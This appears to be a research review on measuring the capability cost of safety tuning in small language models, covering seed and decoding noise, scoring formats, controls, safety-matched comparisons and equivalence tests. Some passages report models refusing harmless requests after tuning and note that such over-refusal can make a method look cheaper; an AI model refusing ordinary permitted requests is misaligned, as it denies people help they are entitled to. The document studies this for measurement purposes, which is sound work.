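In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), Madaan, Singh and colleagues pretrained ten 7B models from scratch that differed only in their initial weights. They tested each model at 21 points during training and averaged the standard deviation between seeds. They compared this with a 95% interval for the error from sampling questions. The last column below shows the half-width of that interval divided by 1.96, which makes the two figures comparable.

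| Test | Average final score | Standard deviation between seeds | Standard error from questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, lettered | 25.9% | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| MMLU, cloze | 37.5% | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| HellaSwag | 70.1% | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| ARC-Challenge | 39.7% | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| GSM8K | 4.1% | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| HumanEval | 11.9% | 1.11 | 2.03 |

Madaan and colleagues note that seed variation is generally well below the 95% interval. That comparison makes seed variation look somewhat smaller than it is, since the interval extends about two standard errors on each side. On lettered MMLU, where the models scored at chance, seed variation is larger than the standard error. Independent guessing would produce a spread of about 0.37 points, so the extra variation probably comes from models that favour different letters.

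Cloze scoring cut the seed noise on MMLU by more than half, and the models scored 12 points above chance. Cloze scores also rose steadily during training, while lettered scores did not. Madaan and colleagues therefore recommend cloze versions for comparing smaller models (about 7 billion parameters) during pretraining. In a 13B model that they trained separately, the lettered score jumped after about 800 billion tokens and overtook the cloze score, so the advice fits only models that cannot yet answer by letter.

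They also suggest replacing accuracy with the probability that a model assigns to an answer. They compare the measures by signal-to-noise ratio, which is the average score divided by the standard deviation between seeds, and probability has the higher ratio on every test. But the average score includes what a model would get by guessing. If only the score above chance counts as signal, the ratio on cloze MMLU is about 100 for accuracy and about 50 for probability. On ARC-Challenge, probability still has the higher ratio, about 26 compared with 17 for accuracy.

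These results come from pretraining, but a study of the alignment tax usually starts from one pretrained model, so its seed noise comes only from tuning. That noise may be smaller, although the Greek study shows that it need not be. Pretraining seeds matter when a researcher wants to know whether a tax found in one base model would appear in another made the same way. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy among 1.3B models pretrained with eight seeds. The differences remained when the data order was fixed and only the starting values changed. HellaSwag was relatively stable, as it was in the 7B models.

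### Noise from writing the answer

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models, of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on three sets of mathematics problems, with 20 runs per model that differed only in the decoding seed. Two of the sets are small, so one extra right answer raises the score by 3.3 points on AIME'24 (30 problems) and 2.5 points on AMC'23 (40 problems).

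The paper describes standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between seeds. Its later results, averaged over ten seeds with settings tuned for each model, mostly show 2 to 8 points on the small tests. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B scored 28.7% on AIME'24, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. It scored 84.9% on MATH500, which has 500 problems, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points over three seeds.

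The usual standard error for a score of 28.7% on 30 problems is 8.3 points, larger than the 4.8 points that decoding produced. When a model is rerun on the same problems, its score changes only because of problems it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. The standard error also includes variation from the choice of the 30 problems, which reruns don't reduce.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten decoding seeds on small tests. Averaging ten runs would reduce the 4.8-point spread to about 1.5 points and take far less compute than ten training runs. They used this procedure to retest several 1.5B models whose developers had reported gains from reinforcement learning. The developers of Open-RS had reported improvements of 10 to 15 points on AIME and two other tests. In the retest, the three Open-RS models scored between 28.9% and 31.3% on AIME'24, no significant improvement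 on the original model's 28.7%. If noise can produce an apparent gain of that size, it can also produce an apparent loss.

Always choosing the most probable token removes the randomness of the decoding seed, but it lowered the scores in these tests and doesn't guarantee identical results on other machines. The same 1.5B model's AIME'24 score varied by up to 8 points across five computing clusters, and Hochlehnert and colleagues saw such differences even after averaging over several seeds. A researcher who tests the starting model on one machine and the tuned model on another adds this variation to the measured tax.

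Training and decoding noise also affect safety scores. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds and measured how harmful its answers were. They scored the answers once without random decoding, to isolate the effect of the training seed, and once with it. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, depending on the seed. Fine-tuning raised harmfulness above the base model's level in every case despite this noise, but variation this large would obscure a 0.05 difference between two safety methods.

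### Do small models vary more than large ones?

There is some evidence that small models differ more across seeds than large ones do. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the next-token probabilities of models of several sizes, each pretrained with different seeds. Late in training, the larger models became more alike across seeds, but the smaller ones never did. This does not show that small models' benchmark scores vary more, because two models can disagree about the next token and still have the same accuracy.

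In the benchmark data, the spread in scores shows no clear trend with model size. In the Nepali study, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.70 for the 8B model, within the range of 0.62 to 0.97 for the 2–3B models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill's decoding spread was larger at 7B than at 1.5B on AIME'24 (6.3 points against 4.8) but smaller on AMC'23 (2.7 against 3.9). The widest training-seed spread in accuracy came from the Greek study's 36B model.

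*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports only a weak correlation (−0.25) between training set size and variance across seeds, which is limited evidence that small safety datasets add to the noise.

Finding out whether the variation between seeds depends on model size would take many more runs. With three seeds at each size, the difference between two standard deviations is significant at the 5% level only if one is more than six times the other. With ten seeds at each size, one must still be about double the other. None of these studies trained models of several sizes on the same safety data with that many seeds.

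## Do tax estimates from 7B models hold for 1–3B models?

Recent estimates of the alignment tax come mostly from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and they are a weak guide to how many points a smaller model will lose. The estimates vary widely even among models of that size. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, the same safety tuning lowered the instruction-following score of an 8B model by 26 points and that of a 7B model by 1 point. When they tuned three sizes of one model family, the losses followed no consistent trend, although the smallest model, at 0.5B, lost the largest share of its ability to follow instructions.

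### Which models the studies tested

In early work, Askell and colleagues compared models of several sizes, and Ouyang and colleagues tuned models from 1.3B to 175B. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reported that RLHF lowered the scores of small models but not of large ones. The clearest exception to the claim that the evidence comes from 7B models is the 2023 work of Lin and colleagues. They ran their main experiments on OpenLLaMA-3B because it was cheaper to train than a 7B model and had public pretraining data.

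The claim fits later work better. Huang and colleagues used a 32B model, but *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* used 7B and 8B models, and *Alignment Pretraining* trained its own at 6.9B. Sun and colleagues drew their main results from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested three 7B models in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, and Feng, Ding and colleagues (2025) reported safety results for Llama 3 8B in *ERPO*. Even the 2026 papers on existing models mostly tested ones released in 2023 and 2024.

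The table compares four of the studies. IFEval checks whether a model obeys instructions that a program can verify, such as a minimum length. HHH tests whether a model picks the more helpful, honest and harmless of two answers.

| Study | Models | Capability tests | Scoring | Reported change | Repeat runs and intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 3B, then 7B | Common sense, reading, translation | Accuracy, F1 and BLEU; lettered or cloze not specified | Reading and translation fell; common sense rose, then fell | Three seeds for one method, best run kept |
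| Sun and colleagues | 7B and 8B, with a comparison at 0.5B, 3B and 7B | MMLU, IFEval and four others | Each test's official metric | At 7–8B, MMLU fell 0.1 to 4.9 points and IFEval 1.1 to 26.1 | One score per method, no interval |
| Zhao and colleagues | Three 7B models | GSM8K, HHH and two others | Each test's original settings | With DPO, GSM8K rose 0.5 to 1.1 points; HHH moved between −5.9 and +1.8 | One score per method, no interval |
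| *Alignment Pretraining* | 6.9B | Seven common benchmarks | Average over the seven | A loss of at most 4 points | Error bars over eight prompt variations, for the misalignment scores |

The 4-point figure from *Alignment Pretraining* measures a different effect from the other figures. It is the loss from adding invented documents about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining data, before any safety tuning. *Alignment Pretraining* also gave its models a billion tokens of multiple-choice practice to teach them the test format. A small model without that practice might gain or lose points because of the format, an effect that the practice largely removes.

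Each 6.9B run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end AI processor, which makes repeat runs expensive. Some of the 4-point average loss could be chance variation between pretraining runs. But Madaan and colleagues measured seed noise of only about 1 point or less on each test at 7B, which is unlikely to explain a loss that large.

### Models of the same size that lose different amounts

Sun and colleagues tuned both of their main models on the same 10,000 harmful requests, with refusals written by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the good answers. The table shows the change in each score, in points. StrongReject measures how well a model resists harmful requests, which here were disguised with two jailbreak techniques, so an increase means a safer model.

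| Model and training | StrongReject | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | +40.7 | −1.1 | −10.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DPO | +41.1 | −4.9 | −26.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT then DPO | +43.3 | −2.1 | −24.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SFT | +45.7 | −1.5 | −7.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, DPO | +18.8 | −0.1 | −1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SFT then DPO | +50.7 | −1.4 | −12.4 |

Part of the 25-point gap between the two DPO results on IFEval reflects how much each model learned, since DPO made Llama much safer than it made Qwen. That doesn't explain the results for SFT followed by DPO, where Qwen gained more safety than Llama but lost half as much on IFEval. Two models of nearly the same size, trained on the same data, therefore had very different alignment taxes, and the predicted loss for a 2B model would depend on which one the prediction was based on.

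Zhao and colleagues found similar disagreement with milder training. They used 20,000 preference pairs, half about harmful questions and half about harmless ones, and trained each model once through the data. These are the changes after ordinary DPO:

| Model | StrongReject (no jailbreaks) | GSM8K | HHH | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | +3.5 | +1.1 | −1.8 | 0.0 |
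| Mistral 7B v0.3 | +23.2 | +0.8 | −5.9 | −1.6 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | +11.3 | +0.5 | +1.8 | +0.3 |

One of the three shows a small tax, one a small bonus and one no change. The GSM8K gains are 14, 10 and 7 more correct answers out of 1,319, all within sampling error. Mistral's drop on HHH, 13 of 221 questions, is less likely to be noise, but HHH tests the preferences that safety tuning is meant to instil, so it is an odd measure of general capability.

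Size is also a poor guide to what these models could do before tuning. Vicuna 7B solved 16% of the GSM8K problems, while Qwen2 7B solved 71%. Some models that fit on a phone, such as the best one in *Profiling Lightweight Large Language Models*, do far better than Vicuna.

### One recipe at three sizes

The most direct evidence on size comes from Sun and colleagues, who compared Qwen2.5 models with 0.5B, 3B and 7B parameters. All three were already chat models when the safety tuning began.

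| | 0.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU before | 37.1% | 65.4% | 73.5% |
| MMLU change, SFT | −0.6 | −2.2 | −1.5 |
| MMLU change, DPO | −0.4 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| IFEval before | 22.6% | 54.7% | 64.3% |
| IFEval change, SFT | −5.4 | −3.3 | −7.0 |
| IFEval change, DPO | −6.5 | −2.2 | −1.1 |
| StrongReject change, SFT | +48.1 | +26.1 | +45.7 |
| StrongReject change, DPO | +36.3 | +16.7 | +18.8 |

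On MMLU, the 3B model lost the most after both SFT and DPO. On IFEval, the 7B model lost the most after SFT and the 0.5B model lost the most after DPO. The loss shrank steadily with model size only on IFEval after DPO.

The MMLU differences are too small to rank the models. The reported scores are all consistent with a 1,400-question test, about a tenth of the full set, which gives each score a standard error of about 1.2 to 1.3 points. After SFT, the 0.5B model got 8 fewer questions right, the 3B model 31 fewer and the 7B model 21 fewer. Under the McNemar test, a net loss of 31 is significant at the 5% level if fewer than about 250 answers switched between right and wrong, which seems plausible for the 3B model. The 0.5B model's net loss of 8 would be significant only if fewer than 17 answers switched, which is very unlikely for a model that guesses often.

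The IFEval result for the 0.5B model is much firmer. The scores match a test of 541 prompts, on which the model's successes fell from 122 to 93 after SFT and 87 after DPO. The McNemar statistic is lowest if the original and tuned models succeeded on entirely different prompts. Even then, it would be (122 − 93)² / (122 + 93) = 3.9 for SFT, just over the 5% significance threshold of 3.84, and 5.9 for DPO.

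The McNemar test ignores variation between training seeds. The paper reports no repeat runs, but another of its experiments gives a rough idea of this noise. Sun and colleagues trained the 7B model four times with their own variant of DPO, changing only the number of reference examples. With 50, 100, 150 and 200 examples, the IFEval scores were 61.2%, 64.3%, 61.9% and 63.4%. The scores show no trend, so most of the spread, a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, is probably chance. If the noise is similar at other sizes, the 3B and 7B losses after DPO could be due to chance in a single run, but the 0.5B loss is more than four times that standard deviation.

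Some other figures in the paper look noisy. What appears to be the same tuned 7B model has an HHH score of 89.97% in the main comparison and 87.07% in the size comparison. Either a repeat evaluation moved the score by 2.9 points or one of the numbers is a mistake. Most of the HHH changes in the size comparison are smaller than that gap.

### What a score of zero means

SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions without answer options, gives the most extreme result. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 0.69% before safety tuning, 0.09% after SFT and 0.00% after DPO, or 30, 4 and 0 correct answers.

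After DPO, the score fell by only 0.7 points, but that was 100% of the original score, so the loss can look either trivial or catastrophic. Neither figure shows whether the model forgot the 30 facts, because it would also score zero if it had started declining to answer or answering in a form that the grader doesn't accept.

Results for the larger models suggest that scores depend heavily on answering habits. When Sun and colleagues used their own method for SFT followed by DPO, Llama 3.1 8B's SimpleQA score rose from 1.90% to 3.28%, or about 60 more correct answers. The safety examples were refusals, which don't teach the facts SimpleQA tests, so the model had probably become more willing to give answers it already knew. A change in habits could also remove 30 correct answers. Counting how many questions the 0.5B model declined before and after tuning would help show whether that happened.

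Scores this low also distort averages. Sun and colleagues summarize each method by its "average gain", the mean of the percentage changes on ten safety and capability tests. For Qwen2.5 7B after SFT, the average gain is +33.9%. About 30 points of that come from one safety test, where refusals of toxic requests rose from 16% to 64.2%. Among the capability tests, the drop from 3.33% to 0.79% on SimpleQA affects the average 37 times as much as the 1.5-point drop on MMLU. Sun and colleagues warn readers to check the individual scores as well. Smaller models start closer to zero, so their percentage averages would be even more sensitive to a few answers.

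### Why small models could lose more

The usual argument is that a small model has less spare capacity. It must store a new behaviour in fewer parameters, so the new behaviour is more likely to overwrite something useful. Sun and colleagues describe one way for this to happen. During training, each example produces a gradient, a list of numbers showing how a small change to each parameter would change the model's error. The model then takes a small step against that gradient. A safety step changes the model's error on general tasks by approximately

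change in general error ≈ −(step size) × (general gradient · safety gradient)

The dot product multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. If the sum is negative, the gradients conflict and the safety step makes the model worse at general tasks. If it is zero, the step does no harm, at least while steps are small.

Sun and colleagues propose a method that removes the conflicting part. It computes general gradients from 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones, then subtracts the part of each safety gradient that lies along those two directions. It recalculates the directions regularly because they shift during training.

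Having few parameters would not by itself create much conflict between safety and general-task gradients. If the gradients pointed in unrelated random directions, the share of a safety gradient's squared length lying along two general-task directions would be about 2 divided by the number of parameters, or 4 parts in a billion for a 0.5B model. Any substantial conflict must come from the model using the same parameters for safety and general tasks. Small models may do this more than large ones, but Sun and colleagues leave measuring gradient conflict to future work.

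The method's gains provide some indirect evidence. Compared with ordinary DPO, it raised IFEval by 6.3 points at 0.5B but by only 0.4 at 3B and 0.2 at 7B, which fits the idea that the smallest model suffers more interference. After SFT, though, the gains were 6.7, 2.6 and 5.7 points, so the 7B model benefited nearly as much as the 0.5B model.

Training can also fail outright at 3B. Lin and colleagues used PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. When the penalty for differing from the starting model was too weak, their models collapsed before reaching the highest reward, a pattern they saw across more than 20 runs. Collapsed models would suddenly refuse prompts or write incomplete sentences, so scores on any benchmark of written answers would show an enormous tax.

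Lin and colleagues ran the final PPO settings with three seeds and kept the best model. Leaving out the other two runs probably understates the average loss. They didn't repeat the PPO runs at 7B, so their results don't show whether larger models collapse less often.

### Why a small model's losses could look smaller

The floor effect can make equal damage look unequal. On MMLU, the 0.5B model started 12.1 points above chance and lost 0.57 points after SFT. The 3B model started 40.4 points above chance and lost 2.2. The 3B model lost almost four times as many points, but as a share of the score above chance, the losses were 4.7% and 5.5%, practically the same given the noise. The 7B model lost 3.1% of its score above chance.

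The proportional losses differ more between models on IFEval, which has no answer options to guess from. The 0.5B model lost 24% of its score after SFT and 29% after DPO. The 3B model lost 6% and 4%, and the 7B model lost 11% and 2%. But IFEval scores can fall because of changed habits as well as lost ability. A model trained on short refusals may write shorter answers to everything and so fail any prompt that sets a minimum length.

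Unequal safety gains could also hide capability losses. SFT raised the 3B model's StrongReject score by only 26 points, compared with 48 for the 0.5B model and 46 for the 7B model. More training might have made the 3B model as safe as the others, but it would probably have reduced its capability further. The 3B model's small loss on IFEval after SFT may therefore partly reflect incomplete safety tuning.

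Matching models on safety is also hard, because different safety tests can move in opposite directions. Sun and colleagues also measured how often the models refused questions based on stereotypes. The 0.5B model's refusal rate fell from 94% to 79% after SFT and to 66% after DPO, while its StrongReject score rose sharply. The 3B model refused all of these questions throughout. Feng and colleagues found a similarly awkward result at 8B, where adding DPO after SFT raised Llama 3's rate of harmful answers on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 24% to 48%.

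The method Feng and colleagues propose would create a further problem for small models. It trains a model to write out some reasoning about the safety of every request before answering. Llama 3 8B trained this way gave no harmful answers to the plain HarmBench requests. But first-token grading would miss such a model's answer letter because the reasoning comes first, and a small model may also struggle to reason at length and still finish in the expected format. For these reasons alone, a capability loss measured at 8B with one grading method could be much larger or smaller at 2B.

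### When a 7B estimate is a fair guide

The best argument for applying 7B results to smaller models is that many of the problems with measuring small models come from their low scores rather than their size. Qwen2.5-3B gets 65% on MMLU, well above chance, so its score has plenty of room to fall. If small models are hard to measure because of the floor effect and poor letter binding, a 3B model without those problems should behave much like a 7B model.

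The MMLU results of Sun and colleagues are consistent with this. The 3B model lost 0.7 points more than the 7B model after SFT and 0.6 more after DPO. If a tenth of the answers flipped, each loss would have a standard error of about 0.8 points, so gaps of this size could easily be chance. The 7B losses would have predicted the 3B losses to within about a point.

Findings about which remedies work may carry over between model sizes better than estimates of the loss. Lin and colleagues found that averaging a 3B model's weights with its weights from before RLHF recovered much of the lost capability. They then tried a refined version on Zephyr-7B-β, which was trained with DPO. Reading comprehension rose from 37.5 to 38.9, translation from 36.6 to 37.2, and common sense by only 0.2. Reading and translation were also the abilities that had fallen steadily in the 3B model. The 7B model also beat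 GPT-4 slightly more often in a comparison of answers. Sun and colleagues' method likewise raised IFEval scores at all three sizes, though by very little at 3B and 7B after DPO.

Results from 7B models are weaker evidence than they first appear, because 7B and 8B models also score near chance on some tests. On GPQA, a set of very difficult four-option science questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 22.9% before safety tuning and 26.9% after SFT and DPO. Both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the apparent 4-point gain probably means little. Researchers should therefore check a model's starting score on each test as well as its size. A 7B model is likely to be a better guide to a small model if the two have similar starting scores and similar earlier training.

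Even a well-chosen 7B model leaves a large gap in the evidence. The size comparison by Sun and colleagues skips 1B, 1.5B and 2B, where letter binding varies most between models. It also covers only one model family. Llama 3.1 8B lost far more than Qwen2.5 7B, so a 1B Llama model might lose far more than a Qwen model of the same size.

Models below 1B seem to lose proportionally more on instruction following, based on one training run per method at that size. Between 3B and 7B, the evidence does not show which size has the larger tax. The MMLU losses are slightly larger at 3B, but the IFEval loss after SFT is larger at 7B. The 3B model also gained less safety than the 7B model with both methods.

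## How should the tax on a small model be measured?

A researcher who measures the alignment tax has to deal with each source of error separately, because the remedy for one leaves the others in place. Training more seeds does not correct for a new letter preference, and rotating the answer options does not reduce seed noise. A careful protocol has six steps:

| Step | What the researcher does | Error it removes or exposes |
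|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose tasks | Keeps tests on which the untuned model scores well above chance | Floor effect |
| 2. Score in several ways | Reports lettered scores with rotated options, cloze scores and written answers | Changes in answering habits |
| 3. Repeat and control | Trains several seeds, with and without the safety content | Seed noise, and effects of any further training |
| 4. Match safety | Compares capability at the same level of safety | Unequal safety gains |
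| 5. Test for equivalence | Checks whether the tax is smaller than a stated margin | Mistaking a weak test for proof of no loss |
| 6. Publish every answer | Releases results for each question and each run | Hidden scoring mistakes |

The steps come from research on pretraining data, compression, reasoning and safety. No published study appears to combine all six for a small safety-tuned model.

### Choose tasks with room to fall

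Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) faced a similar problem in *FineWeb2*, where they compared sources of pretraining text in nine languages by training models of 1.46 billion parameters. Because these models scored near chance on many tests, the researchers defined four properties of an informative test, measured them on 197 candidates, and kept 84.

| Criterion | What it measures | Minimum |
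|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | Rank correlation between training step and score, averaged over models (1 if every checkpoint beats the one before) | 0.5 |
| Signal against noise | Average score divided by the standard deviation between four models trained with different seeds | 20, waived for written answers |
| Distance from random | Best final score minus the chance level, divided by the standard deviation between seeds late in training | 3 |
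| Stable ranking | How well the ranking of the models holds from one checkpoint to the next (1 if identical, −1 if reversed) | None |

Penedo and colleagues found no reliable threshold for stable ranking, so they reported the ranking score without setting a cutoff. The score can still be a useful warning. Belebele, an Arabic reading test, easily met the other three criteria but had a ranking score of 0.13, meaning the order of the models changed a lot between checkpoints.

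A benchmark can pass the signal-to-noise test even when models are only guessing, because correct guesses count as signal. Madaan and colleagues' ten 7B models scored at chance on lettered MMLU, yet their signal-to-noise ratio is about 45, more than twice the minimum. Their distance from random is only about 1.6, so lettered MMLU fails on that measure.

The thresholds suit comparisons of pretraining data but are too lenient for measuring the alignment tax. If the standard deviation between seeds is 1 point, a model that scores 28% on a four-option test meets the minimum distance from random, although it can lose only 3 points before it reaches chance. If a researcher can detect a 2-point tax, the model must start at least 20 points above chance, at 45% or higher, for them to detect the loss of a tenth of that margin. At 45%, a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 allows a standard deviation of 2.25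 points, and detecting a 2-point tax would take about 27 runs per arm. A ratio of 45 keeps the standard deviation to 1 point.

Measuring steady improvement requires pretraining checkpoints, which developers often don't publish. Without them, an outside researcher can still apply the other criteria to repeated tuning runs.

The researcher should also use different questions to choose the tasks than to measure the tax. Otherwise, a task may qualify because the untuned model made lucky guesses, and the score on that task will tend to fall after any further training. Existing validation sets are large enough for choosing tasks. Lee and colleagues list 299 validation questions for ARC-Challenge, which give a standard error of about 2.9 points at 45% accuracy. That is too imprecise to measure a tax but precise enough to confirm that a model is far above chance.

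Penedo and colleagues combine tests by rescaling each score so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1, and they count anything below chance as 0. The rescaling is useful for measuring the tax, but the cut-off at 0 can hide part of the loss. For example, a model that falls from 27% to 23% on a four-option test loses 5.3 points on the new scale, but the cut-off reduces the measured loss to 2.7.

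### Score each question in several ways

Lettered scoring should use every rotation of the options (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC), so that a model that always answers "B" scores exactly 25%, whatever the answer key. This takes four prompts per question, or 56,168 for MMLU, whereas using every possible order would take 24 per question.

Rotating the answer options removes the effect of a constant position preference on accuracy, but it doesn't help a model that is weak at matching letters to answers. Abbas and colleagues recommend also reporting how often a model picks the first option, so that readers can see whether the preference changed.

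They go further and advise researchers to measure the effect with cloze scoring and not to check it against lettered scores, because the two formats disagreed in their small models even after full rotation. They treat a cloze result as established only if different length corrections agree on its direction and significance.

That advice suits a model that can't answer by letter, but it suits Qwen3-1.7B less well, since that model did far better with letters on ARC-Challenge in Sood and Savelka's tests. A better rule is to choose the main format from the untuned model's scores on the validation questions, use it for every run, and report the other format's scores beside it. Choosing the better format separately for each model would bring back the error of subtracting a letter score from a cloze score.

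Tests with written answers measure what a user would see, but they need a separate count of answers in the wrong format. In the Greek experiments of Kirouane and Petrocheilos, fine-tuning appeared to lower the mathematics score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 92.9% to 83.3%. About 18% of the tuned model's answers lacked the final line that the prompt asked for. Among answers that had the line, the score was 96.0% before fine-tuning and 95.8% after. The second comparison may overstate the tuned model's ability, because the model perhaps left out the line more often on hard questions, but it suggests that most of the 9.6-point loss came from formatting.

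Researchers should retest the starting model whenever they test the tuned ones, using the same software and settings. Kirouane and Petrocheilos retested the starting model of a reinforcement-learning experiment, which they had already fine-tuned to reason in Greek. Only 1.1% of its answers lacked the final line, compared with 24% in their earlier run. A default setting had switched off the model's reasoning without causing a crash or a warning. Without the retest, they would have compared a model that reasoned with one that did not.

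### Train several seeds and a control

Each arm of the experiment needs several runs with different seeds. Even with many runs, the safety arm alone can't show whether the safety content caused a loss, because any further training might have done the same. The experiment therefore also needs a control arm, which should have the same number of examples and training steps as the safety arm, and answers of similar length.

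Kirouane and Petrocheilos ran a control of this kind when they used reinforcement learning to repair their Greek model. They rewarded the model for correct answers, for using the requested format and for finishing within the length limit. In the control arm, the reward was a random number instead. Both arms started from the same checkpoint and used the same prompts, data order, seed and number of steps. Before training, they committed in writing to withdraw any result that the control matched.

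| Measure | Before | Random reward | Real reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers without the requested final line | 24.1% | 22.1% | 2.5% |
| Answers leaked into the reasoning | 3.5% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy | 73.7% | 74.0% | 77.2% |

Random rewards barely changed the model, so the improvements in format came from the real reward. Accuracy rose by 3.5 points, but Kirouane and Petrocheilos did not claim a gain because their scores had varied by 7.7 points between seeds. Two other arms with slightly different rewards also reached about 77%. All the arms used the same seed, though, so their agreement can't replace repeat runs.

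For DPO, a researcher could imitate this control by randomly choosing which answer in each pair counts as preferred. For SFT, the nearest equivalent is to replace the harmful requests and refusals with harmless requests and ordinary answers. However, random preferences still expose the model to harmful text, and ordinary answers may teach it something useful that raises its score. Running both controls would show whether the estimated tax depends on which one is used.

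Another control tests whether a change comes from the new content or from the training process. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on general questions with human-written answers, then repeated the training with answers the model had written itself, using five seeds for each version. The human-written answers made the model much more harmful, while its own answers had far less effect and at one point made it slightly safer. Fine-tuning itself therefore did little damage to safety. The same control could show whether fine-tuning itself damages capability.

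### Compare at the same safety level

A model trained for longer is usually safer but may also lose more capability. To compare two methods, a researcher can save several checkpoints from each run, measure safety and capability at each one, and interpolate between them to estimate capability at a chosen level of safety. Suppose one checkpoint handles 84% of harmful requests safely and scores 44.0% on a capability test, and the next handles 92% safely and scores 42.8%. The estimated capability at 90% safety is 44.0 − (6/8) × 1.2 = 43.1%.

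The control arm has no safety training, so it can't be matched this way. The researcher should instead compare each safety checkpoint with a control checkpoint trained for the same number of steps. The difference in their scores is the tax due to the safety content.

The safety score is itself unreliable, particularly after fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reports scores from SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests, with a language model judging whether each answer complied. When the researchers tested the same model five times with some randomness in its word choice, the scores varied, generally more for fine-tuned models than for untuned ones. More randomness also raised the average harmfulness of the Llama models but had no clear effect on the Mistral models.

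The training seed alone moved a 1B model's harmfulness score by up to 9 points, and an error that large could hide a large tax or make one appear. At the rates implied by the 32B results of Huang and colleagues, it would change the measured tax by about 2 to 5 points. This estimate is rough because the rates come from a much larger model and assume that the tax changes linearly with harmfulness.

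Researchers should record how harmful a model's answers are as well as how often it refuses, because a weak model can fail a safety test by attempting a harmful task and doing it badly. A fine-tuned Llama 1B and a fine-tuned Mistral 7B both counted as having complied with a request for insults, but a separate tool that rates toxicity from 0 to 1 gave the Llama answer 0.04 and the Mistral answer 0.90.

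The choice of judge can matter as much as the seed. Abbas and colleagues compared two automatic judges on the same 86 human-labelled answers. Llama Guard 3, a 1B safety classifier, found 55.6% of the harmful answers, and half of the answers it flagged were harmful. WildGuard, a 7B classifier, found 81.5%, and 78.6% of its flags were right. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* also reports that judges agreed less on smaller models.

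People therefore need to label a sample of answers from every arm. Abbas and colleagues used 100 labels, which were too few to show whether errors changed between versions of the model. Their estimate of one such change had a 95% interval from −23 to +31 points. If a judge finds about 80% of refusals, measuring a change in that rate to within 5 points takes roughly 500 labelled refusals in each arm.

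Researchers should also include refusals of harmless requests in the safety comparison, and report them for each model because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. In quantization experiments by Abbas and colleagues, the average rate of these refusals across eight models rose only from 18.6% to 19.1%, but Qwen2.5-0.5B refused 22.4 percentage points more often and Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 15.2 points less often. If a method reaches the target safety level by refusing harmless questions as well, its tax should not be counted as low.

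### Test whether the loss is small enough

A result of "not significant" means only that the experiment failed to detect a difference. An equivalence test asks whether the data can rule out a difference large enough to matter. The researcher first sets a margin, such as 2 points, and then runs two one-sided tests:

- Can the data rule out a tax of 2 points or more?
- Can the data rule out a bonus of 2 points or more?

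If one test shows at the 5% level that the difference is above −2 points, and another shows that it is below +2, the researcher can call the scores equivalent within 2 points. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −2 and +2. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side.

Suppose the average safety run scores 0.4 points below the average control run, and the standard deviation between seeds is 1 point. With three runs per arm, the 90% confidence interval for the tax runs from −1.3 to 2.1 points. The loss is far from significant, but a researcher can't rule out a 2-point tax. With six runs per arm, the interval runs from −0.6 to 1.4, and the researcher can conclude that any tax is below 2 points.

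The test for a bonus is worth keeping because a bonus of several points from training on refusals would probably mean that the model's answering habits had changed. Someone who cares only about losses could drop the test.

Abbas and colleagues applied equivalence tests to 80 changes in calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Eleven had 95% intervals that excluded zero. With a margin of 0.02, 48 counted as equivalent to zero, and with a margin of 0.03, 68 did. At the smaller margin, at least 21 changes were neither detectably different from zero nor shown to be small. Someone who looked only at significance would have reported these as no change.

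They set their margins well above the average difference between two runs of the same evaluation (0.0035) and well below the largest loss they had measured (0.154). The same reasoning applies to the tax. A 2-point margin makes sense for a model that scores 45% on a four-option test, because it is a tenth of the model's 20 points above chance. For a model that scores 28%, the same margin would allow a loss of two thirds of its 3 points above chance.

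Abbas and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling questions, with the models held fixed. A study of the tax should resample training runs as well, or the interval will leave out seed noise.

### Publish the result for every question

Researchers should release the question, the model's written answer and the probability of every option for each run, as well as the final scores. Abbas and colleagues did this and advise others to do the same, because a record of the chosen option alone can't be rescored under another rule. With the full record, anyone can apply a different length correction, check for a letter preference or run the McNemar test.

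Saved answers also help researchers find their own mistakes. When the Greek baseline gave two very different results, Kirouane and Petrocheilos regraded the saved answers with their current software and got exactly the original 24.1%. The grading had not changed, so the fault had to be in how they had generated the new answers.

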